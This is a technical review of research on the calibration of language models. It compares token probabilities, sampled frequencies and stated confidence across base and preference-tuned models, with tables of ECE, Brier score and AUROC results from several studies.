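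The same distinction applies to language. A model continuing the words "The keys to the cabinet" should give "are" a probability close to how often it follows those words in text. But if a user asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most frequent continuation, the best answer is always "are". The model should then give that answer a probability close to 1, even if the word's probability as a continuation is much lower.

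Wagner and Abend conclude that it is a "category error" to expect a tuned model's output probabilities to match its accuracy. They expect a model trained to respond well to be overconfident, and they count the many reports of overconfidence as evidence for their framework. They use the same distinction to argue that users should ask models for explicit probabilities.

The argument explains why a developer may have no reason to want calibrated answer probabilities. The coin guesser is the worked example with β reduced to zero. But overconfidence is weak evidence for this explanation, since anything that concentrates a model's probabilities would produce it. Pure response prediction would also give every best guess a probability of 1, so the probabilities could not separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, but in tuned models they often do. The penalty that Wagner and Abend mention can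 account for this, but then the probabilities are again a mixture.

Their framework also has to explain why base models are well calibrated on exam questions. Wagner and Abend argue that a request for a prediction can lead even a model trained only on text to concentrate its probability on the best guess. Base models that see several worked questions and answers in the prompt don't do this, probably because people who write answers to exam questions in ordinary text usually know them. A model that matches the frequencies of such text therefore matches how often each answer is right. This resembles a case Wagner and Abend treat separately, in which a speaker has seen how a coin landed and reports it faithfully. If so, whether a model gives estimates or guesses depends on who wrote the answers in its training text, and a question format alone doesn't turn estimates into guesses.

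### Rival explanations

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" to mean that a model virtually ignores minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another, a model that maximizes the reward without a penalty will always give the first. With a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from a reference model that assigns both replies equal probability, the optimal model gives the first reply with probability 0.60 at β = 0.1 and 0.98 at β = 0.01. Preference collapse can occur even if the reward model represents the preferences perfectly.

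Xiao and colleagues trace the bias to the KL penalty, which passes on the reference model's leanings. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximizing expected reward, and argues that the penalty only opposes the collapse. These two explanations correspond to the two terms of the mixture in the formula. The reference model supplies the initial probabilities, and the reward divided by β exaggerates differences in value.

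Each paper also proposes a remedy that would remove the overconfidence in the worked example. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes the probability of a reply proportional to exp(*r*). With the reward learned from comparisons, this gives 0.6 and 0.4. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides the reward for an outcome by its probability, which makes the probabilities proportional to the rewards. With a reward for correctness, this also gives 0.6 and 0.4. So a reward stage doesn't have to produce overconfidence, and the usual objective is part of the cause.

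So far, preference collapse and the action-value account are the same explanation. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* makes preference collapse a competing explanation by arguing that it generalizes to multiple-choice questions. A model that has learned to strongly favor one reply over another would then strongly favor one option, whether or not it is correct. Its confidence would come from this general tendency rather than from how much reward that option would earn.

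The paper's measurements show that the simplest action-value account is incomplete. It fitted a temperature to each of four tuned models chosen for their poor calibration, and tested them on a mixture of three question sets. The ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.113 for a version of Llama 3.1, from 0.142 to 0.060 for Vicuna, from 0.156 to 0.067 for OLMo 2 and from 0.201 to 0.080 for Mistral. The remaining errors are at least four times the 0.013 left in the worked example at β = 0.1, so something more than a calibrated reference and a reward for truth must be involved. It could be a general tendency to collapse, a reward that depends on things other than truth, or a mixture of tests that need different temperatures.

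If models become overconfident before any reward stage, action values can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the damage to calibration in the models they trained occurred during instruction tuning. Vicuna also had an ECE of 0.142 after only instruction tuning on ChatGPT conversations, although *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* lists it as an RLHF model.

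This evidence is confounded because Vicuna was trained to imitate ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. If RLHF narrowed the range of answers ChatGPT gives, a model that imitates those answers will learn the same narrow range. Vicuna's overconfidence could therefore come indirectly from RLHF. Ruling this out would require instruction data from people or from a model without preference training.

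Both stages can also contribute to the same model, since the reference model in RLHF has usually been instruction-tuned already. The formula adds their effects in log-odds. If instruction tuning moves the 0.6/0.4 question to 0.8/0.2 before the reward stage begins, the same reward with β = 0.1 gives a final probability of 0.97. About a third of the total rise in log-odds comes from instruction tuning and two thirds from the reward. Researchers who have a model from each stage can calculate these shares for a real question.

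*Know When You're Wrong* attributes overconfidence to the loss of a calibrating objective. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the data, but DPO and the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO do not. The paper measures confidence from token probabilities, not from the confidence a model states. For tasks with fixed options, it divides the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the labels. For open questions, it uses a version of P(True) with the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rescaled to sum to 1.

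The experiments support the claim about supervised fine-tuning better than the claim about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through GRPO, with each method on the same tasks. PPO appears only in the theoretical argument.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
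| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO slightly improved the ECE, which the paper attributes to the rise in accuracy. Since the model was already overconfident, the experiment can't show what these methods do to a calibrated model. The GRPO run used a β of 0.001, at which the formula predicts a probability indistinguishable from 1 for the 0.6/0.4 question. But the starting model was already nearly certain of most of its answers, so there was little further increase to observe.

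The supervised data came from the training sets of the same benchmarks and included answers labeled as correct or incorrect for the self-evaluation questions, so the model practiced almost exactly the task it was tested on. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* gives better evidence that training on correct answers can restore calibration after a reward stage, and that the effect can generalize. It fine-tuned its four models on 3,000 questions with known answers and then tested them on a different set of questions. The ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.069 for the Llama model and from 0.132 to 0.042 for Mistral, and accuracy rose slightly.

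*Know When You're Wrong* also shows that small differences between near-certain probabilities can still track accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the paper sorted the starting model's answers into ten equal-sized groups by confidence. Average confidence rounds to 1.000 in nine of the groups, yet accuracy across those nine rises from 65% to almost 100%. After DPO, this pattern had partly disappeared, and accuracy in the top eight groups stayed between 92% and 96% with hardly any upward trend.

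A reward equal to the chance of being right would not erase such differences, because the formula gives the answer with the better chance a higher tuned probability, which keeps the questions in the same order. The loss under DPO suggests that the reward it implicitly learned did not closely follow the chance of being right. This is unsurprising because the rejected replies in its training data were randomly chosen wrong labels or, for the open questions, empty replies.

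### Experiments that would tell them apart

A useful experiment would be to train the same reference model with the same reward at several values of β. The formula predicts that the change in log-odds between two answers is proportional to 1/β, with a slope equal to the difference between their rewards. Harm to calibration from instruction tuning would already be present in the reference model and would not vary with β. Rafailov and colleagues trained models at three values of β, but they compared how often a judge preferred the models' summaries and did not compare calibration.

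Such a test would need long training runs, because a model whose training stops early has not reached the best policy, and its probabilities depend on the number of training steps as well as on β. Even a positive result would not rule out a general tendency to collapse, which might also grow stronger as the penalty weakens.

A researcher could separate that habit from action values by rewarding something unrelated to truth. Suppose the second answer in the worked example always contains a particular harmless word, and the reward model adds 0.3 for that word. The rewards are then 0.6 and 0.7, and at β = 0.1 the tuned probability of the first answer falls to 0.36. The model would then give more probability to the answer that is more often wrong, although its information about the question has not changed. If the habit of collapse were the only cause, the model would still become more confident,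 but not in the answer with the bonus.

Ordinary preference training may already contain rewards like this, since people also judge replies by length and tone. Rafailov and colleagues got excessively long summaries from wider searches, which looks like an example. They interpret the length as a sign of over-optimizing the reward. An experiment with a known bonus would be more convincing, because researchers could predict the size of the shift in advance.

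Isolating the effect of instruction tuning requires a model trained on instructions and replies that people wrote, with no reward stage. Zhu and colleagues came close to this by training on OpenAssistant's conversations without a reward, and calibration got worse with repeated passes over the data. Repeated imitation can therefore cause miscalibration by itself, so a tuned model's overconfidence is not enough to show that its probabilities have become action values.

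## The 2023 finding that stated confidence was better calibrated

In an early test of stated confidence, Lin, Hilton and Evans (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model with no preference training, to write a calibrated confidence after each answer. They expected base models to need this training. A year later, Tian and colleagues reported that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other preference-trained models could give calibrated confidence when simply asked, and that the stated numbers often matched accuracy better than the models' answer probabilities did.

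### Training GPT-3 to state a confidence

Lin and colleagues used arithmetic because GPT-3's ability at it differs greatly from people's, so the model could not succeed by copying how sure people usually sound. Their test suite has 21 kinds of task, most of them divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. They took 100 questions from each addition and subtraction sub-task, had GPT-3 answer them, and used the share it got right as the training label for all 100. If GPT-3 got 19% of a sub-task right, they trained it to write "19%" after every answer there, right or wrong. They acknowledge that the labels are crude, since an easy question like 10 × 10 could get a low label because GPT-3 does poorly on most two-digit multiplication.

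They then tested the model on two kinds of question not used in its training. The Multi-answer questions have several right answers, as in "Name any prime number below 208", and GPT-3's median accuracy on them was 65%, against 21% on the training questions. The Multiply-divide questions have one right answer each and are harder. The table compares the stated number with GPT-3's answer-token probability before fine-tuning, with P(True) from a copy fine-tuned on whether each answer was right, and with the single constant that best fit the training questions. The ECE uses bins that each hold the same number of answers.

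| Reading | Brier score, Multi-answer | ECE, Multi-answer | Brier score, Multiply-divide | ECE, Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer-token probability, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| P(True), fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Same constant for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence was the best measure of the model's confidence on Multi-answer and the worst on Multiply-divide. The Multi-answer result is partly explained by the questions having several correct answers. A model that always names a correct prime might put 0.2 on each of five primes, so its answer-token probability would be 0.2 even though it is never wrong. Stated confidence avoids this problem because it is an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. On the questions with one right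 answer, the base model's token probabilities were a better measure than stated confidence, without any further training.

To test whether GPT-3 had only learned a rule of thumb, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They compared it with a version of GPT-3 that stated its confidence in one of five words. The simple model's Brier score was almost as good on Multi-answer (0.297 against 0.290) but clearly worse on Multiply-divide (0.177 against 0.127), so these features can't explain everything GPT-3 had learned. The five words were arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", which worked slightly better than "low" and "high". Because the names have no order of their own, GPT-3 must have learned the scale from the training labels.

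One of their experiments used no fine-tuning. They put between 1 and 50 examples of questions, answers and confidences in base GPT-3's prompt, and calculated its confidence as a weighted average of the five most likely next tokens. With few examples the confidences were visibly miscalibrated, but with 50 they were almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model's. A base model can therefore give fairly well-calibrated confidences on arithmetic with enough examples in its prompt, so the ability doesn't depend on RLHF.

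### Asking tuned models directly

Tian and colleagues were responding to OpenAI's report that post-training had made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated. They tested five models trained with RLHF: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The models wrote their own short answers.

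The simplest prompt in "Just Ask for Calibration" asks for one guess and its probability. Other versions ask for two or four guesses, each with a probability, and the guess with the highest probability counts as the answer. In the two-stage versions, run on ChatGPT, the model first gives only its answer, and a second message asks for the probability. Other prompts ask for a phrase such as "likely" instead of a number, or for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The paper compares the confidence stated in reply to these prompts with each model's sampled answer probability, which is the share of the most common answer among ten replies to a prompt that asks only for a guess.

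The models gave free-form answers, so Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade SciQ and TruthfulQA by checking whether each answer was equivalent to the reference answer. They used GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5's grades there had often differed from a human grader's. A grader that is too strict lowers the measured accuracy, which makes overconfident models look more overconfident than they are.

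The strictness of the grading rule should not change whether stated confidence or token probabilities look better calibrated, as long as both are overconfident. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave the same one-guess prompt to five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared a lenient grading rule with a strict one. The stricter rule changed the difference between the two measures' ECEs by only 0.005 on average where both were overconfident, but by 0.181 where the token probabilities were mostly underconfident.

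The table gives the ECEs that Tian and colleagues measured with the one-guess, one-stage prompt.

| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
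| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The exceptions were both Claude models on SciQ and, by a small margin, Claude 1 on TruthfulQA. According to the paper's abstract, stated confidence often halves the ECE, but with one guess it did so in only three comparisons, all on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, even GPT-4's stated confidence was off by 35 percentage points on average. With four guesses, the ECE fell by at least half in 8 of the 15 comparisons, and GPT-4's fell to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA.

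Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of the accuracy alone is about 1.4 percentage points. GPT-4's improvement on SciQ with one guess, from 0.219 to 0.201, is not much larger than that, and neither is Claude 2's deterioration there. The tables don't include margins of error.

The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When ChatGPT gave its answer first and its probability in a second message, its ECE on SciQ was 0.340, compared with 0.234 when it gave both together and 0.256 for its sampled probability. On the other two question sets, using a second message removed most of stated confidence's advantage over sampled probability. Asking for two guesses lowered the two-stage ECE on SciQ to 0.169. Step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably improve calibration.

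Both GPT models were better calibrated on SciQ and TruthfulQA when they expressed confidence in phrases instead of a single number, even when the phrases were assigned probabilities from a survey of people. GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.241 with phrases and 0.350 with a single number. GPT-4 also chose markedly less confident phrases for TruthfulQA than for the other two datasets, so its stated confidence varied with the difficulty of the questions, at least between datasets. That doesn't necessarily mean it could tell which of its answers were wrong, because it may have recognized TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions as a type.

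### Better calibrated but not always more informative

A user who wants to know which answers to check needs discrimination as well as calibration. Tian and colleagues report a measure they call AUC, which is different from the AUROC. Suppose a user accepts only the answers in which the model is most confident and looks up the rest. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and the AUC is the average accuracy of the accepted answers over all levels of coverage.

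If confidence carries no information about correctness, accuracy is the same at every coverage level, and the AUC equals the model's overall accuracy. A model that is right 65% of the time would get an AUC of 0.65, but an AUROC of 0.5. An AUC of 0.42 on TruthfulQA may therefore mean only that the model is wrong on most questions, not that its confidence ranks answers worse than chance. A prompt can also raise the AUC by producing better answers, without improving the confidence.

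By this measure, stated confidence with one guess beat the sampled probability in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. It did worse on all three question sets for Claude 1 and on two of the three for Llama-2-70B-Chat. The table shows GPT-4 and Claude 1 on SciQ. The researchers calculated the Brier scores after temperature scaling, fitting a separate temperature to each reading.

| SciQ | ECE | ECE after scaling | Brier score after scaling | AUC |
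|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sampled | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.186 | 0.820 |
| GPT-4, one guess | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.165 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4, four guesses | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.185 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1, sampled | 0.216 | 0.149 | 0.195 | 0.786 |
| Claude 1, one guess | 0.265 | 0.103 | 0.247 | 0.663 |
| Claude 1, four guesses | 0.151 | 0.057 | 0.226 | 0.667 |

After scaling, Claude 1's one-guess confidence had a lower ECE than its sampled probability but a much worse Brier score. That score was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 that comes from reporting 0.5 for every answer. Llama-2-70B-Chat showed a similar split on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence had a lower ECE before scaling than its sampled probability (0.071 versus 0.151), but a worse Brier score after scaling (0.186 versus 0.156) and a lower AUC (0.793 versus 0.865). On TriviaQA, the sampled probability had the better Brier score for every model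 except ChatGPT.

The four-guess prompt is the clearest example of calibration improving without confidence getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4 on SciQ, asking for four guesses instead of one cut the ECE from 0.201 to 0.056, but the Brier score and AUC got slightly worse. Temperature scaling the one-guess confidence scores achieves most of the same improvement, with an ECE of 0.084. So the extra guesses seem mainly to have lowered GPT-4's confidence on all questions.

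Tian and colleagues compare this effect to a finding from psychology, that people become less overconfident when they consider reasons why they might be wrong. Listing three alternatives should also lower a model's confidence for an arithmetical reason, because the probabilities of four competing answers should add up to no more than 1. This helps any overconfident model, even one that learns nothing from the alternatives. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4's one-guess confidence was already well calibrated, four guesses raised its ECE from 0.024 to 0.041. For ChatGPT on SciQ, however, the AUC rose from 0.744 to 0.763 and the Brier score improved slightly, so it may have learned something from the alternatives.

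In either case, asking for several guesses changes the task. The guess that a model rates most probable out of four may not be the answer it would give if asked for only one. The sampled probabilities came only from a prompt that asked for one guess, so any benefit from generating several guesses was limited to the stated confidence. A fairer test would also sample repeatedly under the four-guess prompt.

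### Weaknesses of the sampled probabilities

Ten samples give a coarse estimate of a probability. If a model's true probability for an answer is 0.9, all ten samples will be that answer about 35% of the time, making the estimate exactly 1. The same will happen about 90% of the time if the true probability is 0.99, so an estimate of 1 doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The method also tends to overestimate the answer's frequency, because the researchers use the same samples to choose the most common answer and to measure how often it occurs. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers. In ten samples, the more common answer will have an average share of 0.62 by chance, though the true figure is 0.5. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, prove that this bias exists and propose choosing the answer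 with one half of the samples and measuring its frequency in the other half.

With 50 samples per question, the remedy lowered the ECE in all 15 of their comparisons (five commercial models on three question sets), but only by 0.006 to 0.020. Their theory implies that where two answers are nearly tied, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so it might be about twice as large with ten. That could explain the 0.018 advantage of stated confidence for GPT-4 on SciQ, but hardly the 0.095 advantage on TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues also repeated the ChatGPT measurements with 20 samples and saw no meaningful improvement. The small number of samples is therefore probably not the main reason the sampled probabilities did worse.

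It matters more for temperature scaling. After scaling, the one-guess stated confidence had a lower ECE than the sampled probability in all 15 comparisons, which looks like the paper's strongest result. But when all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is exactly 1, and scaling leaves it at 1 at any temperature. Even if the software first replaces that 1 with a slightly lower number, all of those questions still get the same confidence.

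The researchers also estimated ChatGPT's P(True) by sampling. On SciQ, temperature scaling reduced its ECE only from 0.312 to 0.309, and the Brier score after scaling was also 0.309. One would expect these figures if nearly every sample was "True" and about 31% of the answers were wrong. Reading the probabilities directly might have preserved small differences between near-certain answers, which temperature scaling could then have amplified. The 2023 comparison therefore can't show that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities read from the output layer and rescaled. Llama-2-70B-Chat's public weights would have allowed a direct reading, but the researchers sampled its answers as they did for the closed models.

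For the Claude models, top-p sampling at 0.7 probably made the sampled probabilities even more overconfident, which should make stated confidence look better by comparison. Yet Claude 1's sampled probabilities had the lower ECE on two of the three question sets and the higher AUC on all three. With less restrictive sampling, Claude 1's stated confidence might have compared even less well, and the small advantage of Claude 2's stated confidence on TriviaQA might have disappeared.

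The two readings also came from different prompts, and a model may answer a question differently when the prompt also asks for a probability. In that case, the researchers were comparing confidence in two different answers, which may not be equally accurate. Kim and Kang avoided this by keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changing only the prompt used to measure the answer's token probability. They used the three question sets from the 2023 study and questions from MMLU. For answers with several tokens, they took the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities.

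| Prompt before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| A request for a short guess only | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| A request for a guess and its probability | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

After a bare question, the models assign far lower probabilities to the same answers, and those probabilities are a poor guide to which answers are right. A researcher who used the first prompt would conclude that stated confidence discriminates much better, while one who used the third would conclude the opposite. Tian and colleagues worded their baseline almost the same way as the second prompt, under which the two measures discriminated nearly equally well, so their choice of prompt doesn't seem to have biased the comparison much. However, these results are averages over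 small open models, and the effect could differ in GPT-4.

### Whether RLHF is responsible

*Just Ask for Calibration* provides evidence that RLHF damages token probabilities as a measure of confidence, but no evidence that it spares stated confidence. Tian and colleagues compared the token probabilities of Llama-2-70B with those of its chat version and found that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE and the AUC. The lower AUC may mean that tuning made the probabilities less informative, but the comparison can't establish this because the AUC also falls when a model gets more answers wrong.

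The 2023 study did not ask the base model to state its confidence. According to a figure caption, stated confidence reverses some of the degradation from RLHF, but this compares the tuned model's stated confidence with its own token probabilities. The study therefore does not show whether RLHF improved, worsened or did not change the calibration of stated confidence.

Measuring stated confidence in base models is difficult because they often don't follow instructions about format. When Kim and Kang gave the one-guess prompt to base models, they could use 97% of the replies from one but only 12% from another. Worked examples in the prompt can help, as Lin and colleagues showed with GPT-3. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later compared the stated confidence of base and tuned models directly.

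The differences among the tuned models are another reason for caution. All five had gone through RLHF, but Claude 1 was much worse than Claude 2 at stating its confidence, and Llama-2-70B-Chat was less consistent than the GPT models. RLHF is evidently not enough to produce a well-calibrated stated confidence. Tian and colleagues did not determine which factors matter, noting that the companies' secrecy about their training made this hard to answer.

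Tian and colleagues found that, on short factual questions and with a suitable prompt, the stated confidence of several leading models in 2023 was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples of the same model's answers. They did not test long answers, and they left open whether the result would hold for problems that need a lot of reasoning. The result has not held for all later models, even on short questions. Wang and colleagues found that sampled frequencies had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than stated confidence in 12 of their 15 comparisons.

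## Where stated confidence turned out worse

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a month after *Just Ask for Calibration*, reported that language models are highly overconfident when they state their confidence. Xiong and colleagues asked five models for an answer and a confidence on eight sets of questions about arithmetic, common sense, symbolic puzzles, law and ethics. The models mostly stated figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. Reward models that favor confident wording may add to the effect.

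| Model | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

These results contradict the 2023 finding less than they seem to. GPT-4's average ECE is about the same as the 0.19 it averaged on Tian and colleagues' three question sets when it gave one guess. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than sampled probabilities and still be poorly calibrated. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, however, did much worse than in the earlier tests, where both averaged between 0.21 and 0.24.

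Harder questions explain part of that. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.827 with the plain prompt, which asked for an answer straight away. If it was overconfident throughout, it got at most 17% of the problems right while stating an average confidence of at least 83%. GPT-4's ECE was 0.310. With a prompt to reason step by step first, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and its ECE fell to 0.064. But it stated 100% confidence for every answer, so its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.5.

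Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with repeated sampling, using GPT-3.5 on five of the question sets. With step-by-step reasoning, a single stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.250 and an AUROC of 0.564. The share of five sampled answers that agreed did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.187 and an AUROC of 0.730. Asking the model for several guesses, each with a probability, lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.178, slightly below the figure for sampling, but raised its AUROC only to 0.652. In a separate comparison, methods that read the model's internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.605, against 0.522 without such access.

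*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared many datasets, models and prompts and found that the reliability of stated confidence depends strongly on the prompt. Some prompts produced well-calibrated scores, so a bad result with one prompt is weak evidence about how well calibrated a model's stated confidence could be with another.

### Base and tuned models asked the same question

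Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured stated confidence in the same six pairs of open base and tuned models as in their test of answer-letter probabilities. For each MMLU question, they placed one of the four options in the conversation as the model's answer, asked the model how confident it was in that answer, and repeated this for the other three options. The table gives averages over the six pairs.

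| Reading | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with chat template |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 |

In every pair, the tuned model's stated percentages were worse calibrated than its base model's, and worse than its own P(True). The tuned models' ECEs ranged from 0.41 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.71 for Gemma 3 4B.

These figures look far worse than those of Tian and colleagues partly because the test counted the model's confidence in all four options, not just the one it chose. Only one option in four is right, so a model that always stated 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. If the test counted only the chosen answer, and the model was right 73% of the time, always stating 100% would give an ECE of 0.27. The two kinds of figure therefore can't be compared directly. The comparison with P(True) is fair because the researchers also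 used P(True) to rate all four options.

Assigning 25% to every option, without knowing anything about the questions, gives a Brier score of 0.1875. The stated percentages of all six tuned models scored worse than that, between 0.25 and 0.70. Llama 3.1 70B was the only base model to score better, at 0.14.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe scored only the answer each model chose, which is closer to ordinary use. They tested three pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They selected each model's answer using the probabilities it gave the options, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. The table shows the tuned models' results on MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA.

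| Tuned model | Questions | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, answer-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 81.6% | 60.4% | 0.228 | 0.113 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 71.7% | 68.7% | 0.298 | 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CommonsenseQA | 82.5% | 39.0% | 0.470 | 0.127 |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 83.4% | 93.8% | 0.119 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 59.7% | 91.5% | 0.354 | 0.223 |
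| Mistral 7B | CommonsenseQA | 69.2% | 92.2% | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.237 | 0.059 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.159 | 0.115 |

The answer-token probability was better calibrated in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the ninth. Stated confidence could also be too low. Qwen's averaged 39% on CommonsenseQA, where it was right more than 80% of the time. On MMLU its average stated confidence was close to its accuracy, but the ECE was still 0.298, so its confidence must have been far too high for some answers and far too low for others.

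Tuning had a different effect here than in the experiment of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. It raised the error of the answer-token probabilities in all nine cases but lowered the error of stated confidence in six. The gap between the two errors shrank in eight cases, as one would expect from the 2023 finding, but stated confidence never had the lower error.

The results probably disagree because tuning raises stated confidence almost regardless of whether it was too low or too high. Base Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 49% on ARC-Easy and was right 82% of the time, so raising its confidence to 90% made it much better calibrated. But a general increase makes calibration worse when three of the four answers a model rates are wrong, as in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment. If this explanation is right, whether tuning improves stated confidence depends on how confident the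 base model was and how often the rated answers are right.

### Models that nearly always state the maximum

Mistral's and Llama's stated confidence averaged 90% to 94% on all three question sets, although the models' accuracy varied by more than 10 points. Other small models' stated confidence varies even less. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven tuned models 524 TriviaQA questions and asked for an answer and a percentage confidence. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, though they got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a confidence below 50%.

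Stated confidence had done best on TriviaQA in 2023, so easy factual questions aren't enough to make it good. Model size may explain the difference, but the prompts also differed.

The preprint has a single author and tested only one minimal wording for percentages. Its software always took the model's most likely next token, so less likely figures never appeared, which exaggerates the uniformity. Sampling the number repeatedly, or averaging over the possible numbers as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3, might recover some of the variation.

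Cacioli classifies the stated percentages of all seven models as invalid, but the criterion is strict. A model fails if more than 95% of its confidences are on the same side of 50%, so a model whose confidences varied informatively between 55% and 100% would fail. The share of answers at or near the maximum is better evidence. The AUROCs, between 0.527 and 0.683, show that the few lower figures contained some information.

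When a second prompt asked for confidence as one of ten phrases instead of a percentage, most of the models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. This was probably because the prompt asked them to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without asking for an answer. We therefore can't tell from this result whether phrases work better than numbers in small models.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), another preprint by Cacioli, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 other TriviaQA questions. The stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.554, against 0.701 for the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens. The token probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong that the stated percentages mostly left out. The study tested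 one small model with one prompt, but it compared discrimination directly, which few of the other studies do.

### Whose answer the model is rating

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message, and then measured the model's confidence. Averaged over the six tuned models, confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18 when the model stated a percentage and 27 when it used a phrase. The difference in stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 in Qwen3 30B.

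A repeat of the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same three measures. The ECE was also 0.08 to 0.11 higher for answers in the assistant's turn. The effect is therefore not limited to small or open models, though it was weaker in GPT-5.2 than in the average open model.

The result is surprising because tuned models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If sycophancy had dominated, the models would have been more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect "ownership bias" and suggest that a model trusts its own way of producing answers. However, one question used the phrase "your answer" and the other "the answer", so some of the effect could come from that wording.

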